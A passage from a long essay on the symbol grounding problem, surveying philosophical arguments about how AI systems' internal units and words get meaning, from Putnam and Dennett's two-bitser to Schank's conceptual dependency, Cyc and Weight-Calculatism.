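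Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, extended the problem to whole theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out his argument, which starts with an ideal theory that passes every test anyone could devise. The theory is consistent, uses only the standard logic of "all" and "some", and correctly describes the world as infinite. A theorem of logic guarantees that every consistent theory of this kind has a model, a collection of objects that makes its sentences true. A second theorem guarantees a model with exactly as many objects as the world. If each object in that model is paired with a different thing in the world, until everything in the world has a partner, and each word refers to the partner of what it referred to in the model, the whole theory is true of the world. Many other pairings work equally well, so even an ideal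 theory doesn't determine what its words refer to.

### Natural classes and causes

David Lewis replied to Putnam that some interpretations are better than others. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) describes Lewis as holding that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Acquaintance is a natural relation, whereas the relation that links Ann to Cho to degree one is just a list of pairs. On Lewis's view, when the use of words doesn't settle what they refer to, they refer to the more natural candidates.

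Newman had foreseen this kind of reply, and thought it would force its defenders to sort relations into important and trivial ones without a good way to do so. A puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, which Ramidi and Scharp retell, shows the difficulty. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. The definition of "grue" is contrived in terms of "green" and "blue", but a person who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need an equally contrived definition of "green". Simplicity of definition therefore can't show which classes are natural, so Lewis has to treat naturalness as a fact about the world. Researchers working on natural latents are trying to state a related idea mathematically.

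Even if Lewis is right, naturalness mainly helps by ruling out bizarre readings of the robot's "danger" unit, such as hazards before 2050 and lunches afterwards. Engineers worry more about whether the unit means hazards or large, fast-moving shapes, and naturalness doesn't settle that because both are fairly natural classes.

The other obvious answer to Putnam is that causes tie words to things. According to *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam treated causality as a relation as open to reinterpretation as any other. Defenders of causal theories can reply that light connects a camera to a truck, whatever anyone means by "cause". This reply seems right, but it gives up the purely use-based theory, because something other than the relations among the units now helps fix their content.

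### What models recover from text

Researchers can separately measure how much of the human pattern of relations a language model recovers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. "Grounding" in their title means the sensorimotor kind. They used two existing sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, and put nearly the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the 18 rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned movements of parts of the body.

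For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor cases. It was trained on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest to vision. A scale's closeness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in that improvement, but only 26% in the comparison between Gemini and the text-only PaLM. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, since the companies disclosed little about training and the models also differed in other ways.

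The main models in the study date from 2023. When asked how much they experienced things through their senses, they replied that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" do. The questions therefore tested what the models could report about human experience. A low score may reflect what people leave out of their writing, or what a model has learned to report, rather than a limit on what a system without a body can represent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantively improved models' performance. People blind from birth can represent colours much as sighted people do, so a lack of first-hand experience need not leave a large gap.

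Newer models still differ from people in how they use abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and verbal associations, then compared the proportions for each word with people's. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

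The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate nouns on 14 named scales. The best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models came closer to people. In two small Gemma models, the researchers also found internal features that tracked the human ratings, sometimes more closely than the models' own ratings did. Turning up the feature for social content made one model list more social properties. So the models contain this information, but it doesn't play the same role in their free associations as it does in people's. A use-based theory identifies meaning with role, so it should count this as a difference in meaning. If "justice" plays a somewhat different role in a model, the human label fits the model's concept only roughly.

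### How far separately trained systems agree

Systems that learn from different data often arrange concepts in similar ways, and Ramidi and Scharp argue that this helps explain how language models' words get their meaning. A simple rotation can often line up two languages' word vectors well enough to translate words without a dictionary. Researchers have found similar correspondences between text and images, text and speech, and language models and brain recordings. Some of these are slight, with average correlations of only 0.057 and 0.086 in one comparison between brain responses to stories and two sets of word vectors.

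Ramidi and Scharp's explanation is that people use certain words together because certain things occur together in their experience. They reject the grander theory that networks are converging on the fundamental structure of reality, pointing out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese even though dragons don't exist.

They also list ways in which the agreement could mislead. Similar training methods may produce similar geometry even from unrelated data, and some standard measures overstate agreement. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and microphones the frequencies that human ears can hear, so data of every kind already reflect human senses. This last point is a bigger problem for a theory of universal meaning than for the goal of having AI systems share human concepts. But it gives no assurance that a system will share those concepts if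 it learns from data people didn't make for themselves.

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, extended the comparison to a system that learned words by acting. Their simulated agent moved around a small grid containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by imitating 10,000 demonstrations. Its word vectors started out identical, so any differences between them had to come from learning to act. The trained agents escaped from objects in up to 95% of cases, and reached or picked up the right object in 85%.

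Milano and Nolfi then found the 15 nearest neighbours of each instruction in the agent's vector space and counted how many were also among its 15 nearest in another model's space. The share was 0.66 to 0.70 for three language models and for BLIP, which learned from images and captions, though the paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures. It was 0.31 for CLIP, another image-and-text model, and 0.35 for BERT, an older language model. The three language models shared 0.83 to 0.93 of their neighbours with each other.

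This agreement is well above chance, but it may be coarse. If the agent and a language model agreed on which 21 instructions were most like a given one, but ranked those 21 independently, the expected overlap among the nearest *k* would be *k*/21. This is very close to what Milano and Nolfi report for the language model Llama.

| Nearest neighbours compared | Random vectors | Expected if they agree only on a group of 21 | Agent and Llama |
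|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others, so much of the overlap could come from both systems grouping the "pick up" sentences together. That would still be a real similarity, but it would be weak evidence about whether the two systems agree on "key" or "blue". Milano and Nolfi note that they used simple sentences from a closed vocabulary in a single simplified world, and that geometric similarity doesn't directly test whether representations have the same function or causal grounding.

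### Whether language models refer to the world

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement is about the words a model outputs and some is about the vectors inside it, and a good argument about one may not apply to the other.

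Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. On their view, a model receives only form and intends nothing, so its sentences have only the meaning that readers bring to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued against this in 2024, on the grounds that people had already used the words in a model's training text to refer to things. Someone who has only heard of the mathematician Peano can refer to him because the name connects them to earlier speakers, and a model's words may refer to things in the same way.

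Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the inheritance argument but finds it incomplete, since the history of a word doesn't explain how its reference guides what a model does. Rhee proposes that training turns the traces of human reference in text into stable numerical relations, which gives models at most a derivative form of reference. The inheritance argument is strong for names in printed sentences but much weaker for internal units, because a direction in a network's activations has no public history of the kind that the word "Paris" has.

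Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's vectors can refer to things in the world, using the teleological idea that content depends on function. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, which can run through text, and learning must have selected the state for carrying that information. They think some language models meet both conditions, and that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for reference.

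Their clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the ones they rate highly more likely. If raters reward accuracy, training favours internal states that keep track of the facts. Cojocariu describes two other routes in their argument. Predicting text may itself favour states that track the world. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the board. A model may also acquire temporary functions of this kind while it works through a prompt.

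Cojocariu replies that teleological theories are appealing because they fit animals. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so its contact with the world corrects its signals. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language, and only the human raters have contact with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model only borrows the raters' connection to the world. On this view, an organism achieves grounding by living among things, as a child gets to know cats before learning the word "cat".

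An intermediary alone can't disqualify the model, since light stands between the frog and the fly. A better objection is that raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. A state that training selected through their ratings might have the function of tracking the facts or of tracking the raters' opinions, and the two differ whenever the raters are wrong. This is the same problem as with the bacteria's magnets, and the ratings alone don't solve it. It is less serious where the reward doesn't depend on opinion, for instance when a computer runs a program the model has written and checks the result. But such a reward ties the model's states to programs and their outputs, not to trucks.

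Luciano Floridi, Jia and Tohmé take a middle position in a 2025 paper. They argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because the models work with content that people have already grounded. That would explain how models can be so useful even if Cojocariu is right. It would also mean that models depend on people having already written about whatever they are asked to handle.

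Harnad still thinks that grounding requires sensorimotor capacity, and suggests that constraints inherent in human language at large scale may account for some of ChatGPT's apparent coherence. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the octopus, if given a camera, could build vectors from the camera's images, search for the transformation that aligns them with the islanders' words, and so work out which things the words refer to. If the octopus then picked out coconuts, Harnad could agree that it had grounded the word "coconut", whereas a use-based theorist would say that it had already known most of the word's meaning and had only now learned where to apply it.

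## Whether a designer can give a single unit its meaning

A robot that learned by acting may have internal states with meanings that don't come from its engineers, but the engineers can't be sure what those meanings are. A programmer who labels a variable by hand knows exactly what it is supposed to mean, but it may mean that only to the programmer. People who propose basic units with built-in meanings want the designer to know what each unit means and the system to have that meaning itself. There is a simple argument that they can't have both.

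### The designer's dilemma

The argument has three premises:

1. A unit gets its meaning either from a designer's decision or from something the system learns for itself.
2. If the meaning comes from a designer's decision, the unit means what it does only because a person says so. Its content is derived, like that of ink on a page.
3. If the system learns the meaning for itself, the designer has not built it in and can't guarantee what it will be.

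It follows that no designer can give a unit a meaning that is both intrinsic and guaranteed.

*Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller, 2009) poses a similar dilemma for the view that the human mind is a digital computer. If thinking is computation with meaningful symbols, the symbols must have had meanings before any thinking began, so they can't have got them from thinking. If it is computation with meaningless symbols, the mind starts without any attention, interest or intention that could attach a symbol to a thing. Causal links alone can't attach it, because the word "gold" has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to gold. A speaker who means the metal has to want to refer to it. Müller concludes that the computer theory must assume innate meanings in either case. A robot's innate meanings would have to come from its designer, and the second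 premise implies that such meanings would only be derived.

### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, agree that meanings from a designer don't count as grounded. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", nobody may install meanings in a system beforehand or supply them from outside later. The system may have sensors, motors and algorithms, as long as none of these already involves meaning. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals for grounding symbols and concluded that all of them broke the condition.

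One experiment involved Kismet, a robot head at MIT with cameras and a microphone. To teach it the word "green", a trainer showed it a green object and said the word. She then hid the object and brought it back only if the robot looked for it and made a sound similar to the word. Taddeo and Floridi object that the trainer had already paired the word with the object, so the lesson was little different from uploading a lookup table. They also argue that Kismet would use "green" as a name for that one object, as someone might call a black dog "Blackie", and would not apply it to other green things.

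Harnad's learned detectors don't meet the condition either. If a network learns from examples that people have selected and corrected, its grounding comes from those people. If it learns patterns without being given the answers, it still needs built-in biases, and someone has to check afterwards whether the patterns make sense. The robot that learned by acting would also fail, since engineers chose what to reward. This standard seems too strict, because inspecting a pattern neither creates nor removes its connection to horses.

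Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). Their robot consists of two machines. The first moves around a laboratory and enters one internal state in dark places and another in light ones. The second attaches symbols to those states, which serve as the symbols' first meanings. The robot's goals play no part in this process, so Taddeo and Floridi argue that nobody has supplied any meaning.

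In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) replies that without goals the robot can't succeed or fail, so nothing makes its use of a symbol right or wrong. It would be no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun. Any goals it does have must be innate or come from someone else, and Taddeo and Floridi had rejected rival systems for this reason. Müller adds that their condition seems to exclude meanings that a species develops over generations. If humans might fail the condition, an engineered unit's failure doesn't show that its content is only derived.

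### The two-bitser

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that human meanings came from outside. His main example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which he calls a "two-bitser". A US quarter puts the tester into a state, *Q*, and the machine accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight can do the same. This counts as a mistake only because the machine's builders and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

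Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard machine can't tell the two apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then *Q* now means that a quarter-balboa is present, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If a US quarter produces *Q*, that is now an error.

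Most people will accept this about a drinks machine. To extend it to people, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, deal with rival robots and make plans that its owner never foresaw. Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived meaning must accept that this robot's meanings are derived, however sophisticated it is. But Richard Dawkins describes human bodies as survival machines that natural selection built for genes. If the robot's meanings are derived because someone built it for a purpose, Dennett argues, human meanings are derived too. He adds that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about what the state means.

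Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that natural selection doesn't explain human content in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles because someone designed it for that. A person's heart is supposed to have its function because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping blood, but this explanation works only if the person's heart is the same type of thing as the earlier ones. Shape doesn't settle its type, since hearts differ between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common ancestry doesn't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common ancestor but are different types of limb. Classifying organs by function would be circular, because the explanation of a heart's function already depends on its type.

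Even if Nanay is right, this does little to support the view that only natural selection can provide real content, because the same difficulty affects any theory that gets a trait's function from its ancestors. Nanay's position is more favourable to designers, since he accepts that a design is enough to give an artefact its function.

This makes the second premise doubtful. A unit whose function came from someone else lacks original content, but it may still have intrinsic content. The two-bitser's new owner changed what *Q* meant, which seems to count against this, but the owner did so by putting the machine to work because of what it could do. Merely deciding that *Q* meant something else would not have changed its meaning.

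### Design in place of selection

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that theories that base content solely on evolutionary history will struggle with artificial systems. Shea's theory is more flexible because learning can take the place of evolution. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that when learning plays this role, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped reinforce the behaviour in the past. A unit that an engineer wires by hand may have no such history, only the engineer's purpose.

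A part that gets its function from selection must have worked at some time, because selection preserves parts for what they have already done. A designer's purpose doesn't guarantee this, since an engineer installs a part for what it is expected to do, and the expectation may be wrong. Suppose an engineer connects the delivery robot's "danger" unit to an infrared sensor that turns out to register only sunlight. The unit has the function of detecting danger but has never done so. An operator who is told that the unit represents danger would learn only what the engineer had hoped it would detect.

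The engineer could instead build ten versions, run each over a test course, and keep the one that stops for hazards. That version would be in the robot because it had stopped for hazards, much as the frog has its signal because the signal helped feed earlier frogs. Design can therefore substitute for selection history if the designer tests versions and keeps what works.

Dretske thought learning could do more than design to give a machine's states meaning. According to Dennett, Dretske wrote in a letter that an artefact might acquire original content but couldn't have it when it was created. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is still getting its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks such a line. Many neural networks do have something like this line, because engineers stop adjusting the parameters before they release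 the system, but knowing when learning ended doesn't tell us what the network learned.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can determine a state's content only if the rest of the system already uses the state in an organised way. If no other part of the robot responded to its "danger" unit, the unit would have nothing to succeed or fail at, however good its sensor was. A designer therefore has to give the unit a use as well as a cause, which makes it less obvious that a single unit could have meaning on its own.

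### One unit or the whole web

A designer who lists primitives with fixed meanings assumes that what one unit means can be settled without settling the rest. Philosophers call this view atomism. Holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so changing one changes the rest. Molecularism falls between the two and ties each meaning to a few others. Block's example, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, is that "chase" might mean "try to catch".

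*Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) explains that Fodor, an atomist, held that a basic mental symbol for dogs gets its content from a lawlike connection between dogs and the symbol. Its links to other concepts are not part of its meaning on this view. Someone can have the concept of water without the concept of H₂O, even though water is necessarily H₂O, and can have the concept of two without knowing what a prime number is.

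Both Fodor and the holists drew on W. V. Quine. Many philosophers had thought that a sentence such as "No bachelor is married" is true by meaning alone. Quine replied that this view relies on "bachelor" and "unmarried man" having the same meaning, and that nobody had explained sameness of meaning without already assuming that some sentences are true by meaning alone. If he was right, there may be no principled way to separate the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that reflect beliefs about the world. Holists conclude that all of these inferences belong to the meaning, while Fodor concluded that none do.

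The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) shows how the holist's web connects "squirrel" to "Australia" in three steps, through "animal" and "koala". Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, if holism is true, two people can mean the same thing by a word only if they share all their beliefs. Someone who learned that there were four elephants in the Seattle Zoo would then mean something new by "elephant". Two people could also never disagree about elephants, because their different beliefs would give the word different meanings.

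Likewise, if engineers taught a robot about a new kind of kerb, the meaning of every unit would change, and the labels would be out of date after each update. Many holists reply that meanings need only be similar, not identical. Engineers could check for similarity by comparing the pattern of relations among the units before and after an update. But the units' meanings would then be approximate rather than fixed, and someone would have to keep checking them.

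Atomism has problems besides explaining error. The first cat that anyone named was also a mammal and an animal, so the naming alone couldn't settle which kind the word referred to. It is also hard to see how a word like "unless" could have its own causal connection to anything. But atomism does make it easier to explain how meanings combine, which matters for building complex ideas from primitives. People can usually infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but this doesn't follow from "pet" or from "fish", so if meanings were inferential roles, the meaning of "pet fish" would seem not to follow from the meanings of its parts. Block replies that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" is already part of the role of "pet". This reply is consistent with holism, but it means a designer could never finish specifying "pet".

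Even if atomism is true, a unit may need other units to work. A robot can detect heat with a single sensor, but to detect danger it must judge speed, distance and weight. An atomist can say that these judgements keep the "danger" unit connected to danger without being part of what the unit means. But an engineer who changed how the robot estimates speed could still break that connection.

### Moisl's attractors

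Hermann Moisl has proposed a physical mechanism for meaning that doesn't depend on outside observers. In *Dynamical Systems Implementation of Intrinsic Sentence Meaning* (2022), the meaning of a sentence is a point attractor in a set of neural networks with feedback. A point attractor is a state that a system settles into from any nearby state, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. If *F* is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, the attractor is a state *x*\* such that

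*F*(*x*\*) = *x*\*,

and states close to *x*\* move towards it. The words of a sentence arrive in order and drive the system through a series of states, and the meaning is the point where it settles.

*Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism* (Moisl, 2023) explains how single words could get their content. One network receives spoken words and another receives images. Each learns to reproduce its own input after compressing it into a smaller layer, and a third network associates the compressed versions. Moisl gave one such compressing network the 26 letters of the alphabet, drawn on a 12-by-12 grid. Letters that looked alike produced similar compressed states, so the similarities among the states largely matched those among the drawings. Moisl argues that, because of this match, such states are about the things that cause them. The states also drive the system's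 behaviour, and nobody outside has to interpret them.

The proposal provides a causal connection and a stable vehicle, since an attractor survives small disturbances. But a pendulum with friction also has a point attractor, hanging straight down, and that state has no meaning. The content therefore has to come from the similarities and the causes. Newman's argument shows that similarities alone would fit anything with the same structure. Causes narrow the possible meanings but bring back the problem of error. If a smudged E produces the state that F usually produces, nothing in the dynamics determines whether the network has made a mistake or the state means "F or smudged E". Training gives the network a standard of success, but that standard is how well the network copies its input, and a perfect copy of a misleading image would meet it.

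Moisl assumes without argument that Searle was right about computers. He acknowledges that the model doesn't cover "truth" or the general category "human", which have no sensory image of their own.

Moisl's account is partly holist. The 26 letters have 325 distances between them, but one letter alone has none, so a network trained on only one letter would have no structure to match. The account still suggests a reply to Fodor and Lepore. If two networks preserved the distances among the drawings exactly, E and F would be the same distance apart in both, whatever else each network had learned, because the drawings determine that distance. In practice, compression can distort the pattern. Moisl used a standard statistical method to compress the drawings. Reducing each one from 144 numbers to 50 left the letters grouped in the same way, but reducing it to three changed the groups substantially.

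### What a designer can build in

A designer can't give a unit intrinsic content just by labeling it, since renaming the unit changes nothing in the robot. Defining it in terms of other units doesn't work either if those units have no content themselves.

A designed causal connection can ground a unit better than a label can. Suppose engineers connect the "danger" unit to sensors that respond to hazards, let it control the brakes, and keep this arrangement because it prevents collisions in tests. None of this depends on anyone reading the label. Quigley and Maynard would still rate the unit's authenticity as weak, because the robot did not acquire the connection itself, but that rating concerns where the content came from. If teleological theories are broadly right, the unit can have intrinsic content that a designer helped to give it. The first premise of the dilemma was therefore too simple,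 because a designer's decisions and the system's record of success can both contribute to a unit's meaning.

The designer still can't guarantee that content, because a test course may not separate hazards from large, fast-moving shapes. The content isn't permanent either, as the two-bitser example showed. If the robot's owners moved it to a warehouse and kept it there because its "danger" unit was good at spotting forklifts, the unit might come to mean "forklift" even though its wiring and label hadn't changed.

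## Primitives written by hand

In the 1970s, many AI researchers tried to write meaning into programs by hand. A typical system had a fixed set of basic units, rules for combining them, and definitions that turned every other word into a combination of units. If the definitions were right, a designer could break any state of the program down into a short list of units with known meanings.

### Conceptual dependency

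One of the best-known systems was Roger Schank's conceptual dependency. Searle later criticised Schank's story program. In *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975), Schank explained why a program should not store sentences in their original words. People can say the same thing in many ways, so the program would constantly have to check whether two sentences had the same meaning. Schank wanted a canonical form, in which each meaning has exactly one representation. This form could not contain words, because they can be ambiguous and overlap in meaning.

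Schank represented an event as an actor, an act, and whatever else the act requires, such as an object or a recipient. About a dozen primitive acts had to cover every verb. ATRANS transfers possession or control, PTRANS moves something to another place, PROPEL applies a force, MTRANS transfers information, and INGEST takes something into the body. On Schank's analysis, "John bought a book from Mary" contains two acts, each of which causes the other:

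- ATRANS: John transfers money from John to Mary.
- ATRANS: Mary transfers a book from Mary to John.

"Mary sold John a book" would get the same analysis, so a program could answer the same questions after reading either sentence. The acts also distinguish different meanings of the same word. Taking a book from someone is ATRANS, but taking an aspirin is INGEST.

Schank's treatment of danger would give the delivery robot a definition as well as a label. He defines danger as the possibility that an event will harm somebody's physical state, rather than as an act. In "The bees endangered Bill", the bees are the actors, but the sentence leaves out what they might do. The program searches its memory for things bees do that endanger people and finds stinging, which it must break down into primitive acts. With this definition, a robot could work out that a swarm of bees is dangerous. But its "danger"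 unit would be about danger only if its units for harm and physical states were about those things.

Primitive acts also save the programmer from writing separate rules for knowing what one has seen, heard or read, because a single rule attached to MTRANS covers all three. According to Schank, the inferences attached to an act also define it, so a new act joins the list only if it brings inferences that no existing act provides. This is a use-based account of meaning, although the fixed list of units resembles atomism. The programmer decides which acts exist, and ATRANS means a transfer of possession because of the conclusions the program draws from it.

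### Semantic primes and Cyc

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka looked for words that exist in every language and are too simple for anyone to define in simpler terms. Her first list of these semantic primes, in 1972, had 14 entries. The current list has 65, including "someone", "want", "know", "say", "bad" and "because". Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, report that linguists have found the primes in more than 90 languages. In principle, primes alone are enough to paraphrase any other word. A paraphrase of "X lied to Y" in Wierzbicka's style has four lines:

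- X said something to Y.
- X knew that it was not true.
- X said it because X wanted Y to think that it was true.
- People think that it is bad if someone does something like this.

Linguists test a paraphrase by substituting it for the original word in real sentences and checking whether the meaning stays the same. If a paraphrase using only primes would be too long, they allow some simple words that are not primes, called semantic molecules.

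This method suits people, who already know what "want" means. A machine with only the paraphrases would be like Harnad's learner with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, except that its search would end at 65 unexplained words instead of going round in circles. That is far fewer than Harnad's estimate of about 1,000 words, but many of the 65 are harder to ground. A network can learn to detect stripes in camera images, but it is much less clear what would detect "because" or "bad".

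Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, took the opposite approach, with an enormous vocabulary. Lenat wanted to give a computer the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language based on logic. From "every tree is a plant" and "plants die eventually", the program can conclude that trees die eventually. Lenat estimated early on that the project would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had taken more than 1,000 person-years and contained about 24.5 million facts and rules. The staff narrowed down what a term could mean by stating more facts about it, rather than by reducing it to a few primitives, and usually did not reach a complete definition.

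### Winograd's analysis

By the late 1970s, researchers were arguing over whether to represent meanings with primitives or with prototypes, which are descriptions of typical cases. In 1978, Winograd, in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, argued that they had run together three separate choices:

- **What the symbols are.** They could be words, concepts in people's minds, or theoretical entities like the physicist's neutrinos, which are justified if they make the theory simpler.
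- **When a symbol applies.** It could have strict conditions, or it could apply to whatever resembles a typical case or a particular remembered example.
- **How the symbols are related.** They could all reduce to a few primitives, or they could describe one another, as words in a dictionary do.

A designer can use both primitives and prototypes. Schank did, because the inferences he attached to his primitive acts described what typically happens, not what must happen.

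Winograd also thought that people's expectations of primitives came from chemistry and mathematics. Chemists discover the elements by experiment and would all propose the same list, whereas mathematicians choose their primitives and can build the same subject from different starting points. Conceptual dependency only partly fits the six features that Winograd listed as typical of primitives.

| Feature | What it requires | Conceptual dependency |
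|---|---|---|
| Finitude | The stock stays small and fixed as the system covers more | Small but not fixed: Schank added an act called PLAN and expected more changes |
| Comprehensiveness | Primitives can express everything of interest | Schank hoped to express most or all of what language can |
| Completeness | A description in primitives leaves nothing out | No, since "drive" needs information that its acts don't supply |
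| Independence | No primitive is definable from the others | Doubtful, since INGEST looks like a PTRANS into the body |
| Canonicality | Each meaning has exactly one analysis | The main aim of the theory |
| Irreducibility | Primitives have no smaller parts at the same level of theory | Yes, but only because Schank chose to stop there |

Even chemistry lacks completeness, since the formula H₂O doesn't distinguish ice from steam. Winograd found no purely primitive system of meaning, and observed that Schank was moving away from strict primitives. Schank and his colleagues were instead developing standard vocabularies for subjects such as goals and plans. The terms in such a vocabulary are convenient for describing many things, but they may be definable using one another. Winograd concluded that most arguments for primitives in AI were really arguments for such vocabularies. Those arguments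 give no reason to think that the terms have fixed meanings of their own.

Winograd chose not to address how symbols relate to the world. He agreed with Fodor that a program that answers questions is one more thing for a theory of meaning to explain, not a theory of meaning itself.

### Why most words resist definition

A system that defines words from primitives needs correct definitions, which are hard to find. Linguists have analysed "kill", for example, as "cause to die". This definition correctly implies that anyone who has been killed has died. Fodor pointed out in 1970, however, that someone can cause a man to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but cannot kill him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. If the two expressions meant the same thing, both descriptions should be equally acceptable. The paraphrase of "lie" has a similar problem. A guest who praises a terrible dinner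 satisfies its first three lines, but people disagree about whether this is a lie and whether it is bad.

Some words have no sharp boundary for a definition to capture. Winograd cites experiments in which people were sure about typical cups and bowls but unsure about cases in between. People also extend words to new uses, so a definition of "spend" that mentions buying and selling doesn't cover "I spent a week in Boston". Other definitions lose too much detail. Yorick Wilks defended primitives but accepted that the structure of a representation built from them could not distinguish a hammer from a mallet or an axe. Schank represented "drive" as PTRANS by means of PROPEL, then added a "script" containing the ordinary knowledge about driving that those primitives left out.

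A rough definition may be good enough for a program that answers questions about stories. A rough definition of "harm" is riskier in a system that uses it to decide which actions are allowed, because the definition is most likely to fail in unusual cases that its writers never considered.

### McDermott's renaming test

The AI researcher Drew McDermott's 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticised "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains that these are names, such as "understand", that describe what a programmer would like part of a program to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted to making this mistake himself. The same mistake can occur in descriptions of whole systems. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, gives an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. People naturally say that a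 program that extracts information from texts is "reading", and may then believe that it does something close to what human readers do.

McDermott suggested replacing important names in a program with meaningless codes and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes his example, in which IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind. Replacing one name gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay then replaces every name, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), and a reader can no longer tell that it is about happiness. It also proposes asking whether a system could recover a piece of knowledge after someone deleted it. A program that had stored the fact that seven plus six is thirteen could work it out again only if it could add.

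Schank's program would do much better on the renaming test than the single statement about happiness. If its programmers renamed ATRANS and all its other units but kept the dictionary that links English words to them, it would answer questions exactly as before, because its inferences never depended on the names. Cyc has so many facts that a patient codebreaker might work out which code stood for trees. But as Newman showed, a pattern of relations doesn't determine what the codes refer to. Unlike the units in these programs, the delivery robot's "danger" unit responds to actual trucks, and it would still do so after renaming. The test can therefore identify a unit that has nothing but its name, but a program can pass even if none of its units refer to the world.

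### Weight-Calculatism

*Beyond the Black Box* (Hu, 2025) revives hand-written primitives to make AI safer. It presents Weight-Calculatism, a design for AI systems with explainable decisions and adjustable values. Hu Keyi, a student at Tongji University in Shanghai, describes the aim as a periodic table for cognition.

Its basic units are Logical Atoms. The simplest stand for perceptual experiences, such as "red" or "sweet". Atoms for properties, such as "edibility", summarise patterns in these experiences, and an atom for an object, such as "apple", combines several properties. All reasoning uses two operations. In Pointing, one atom activates another, for example because the first causes the second or has it as a property. Comparison takes two streams of information and outputs "same" or "different".

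To make a decision, the system calculates a weight for each possible action:

Weight = Benefit × Probability,

where the benefit is the gain minus the loss. Designers assign Initial Weights to a few basic values, such as survival, knowledge and avoidance of harm. The system traces the benefit of any event back to these, so that

Weight = Σ (Initial Weight*ᵢ* × Relevance*ᵢ*),

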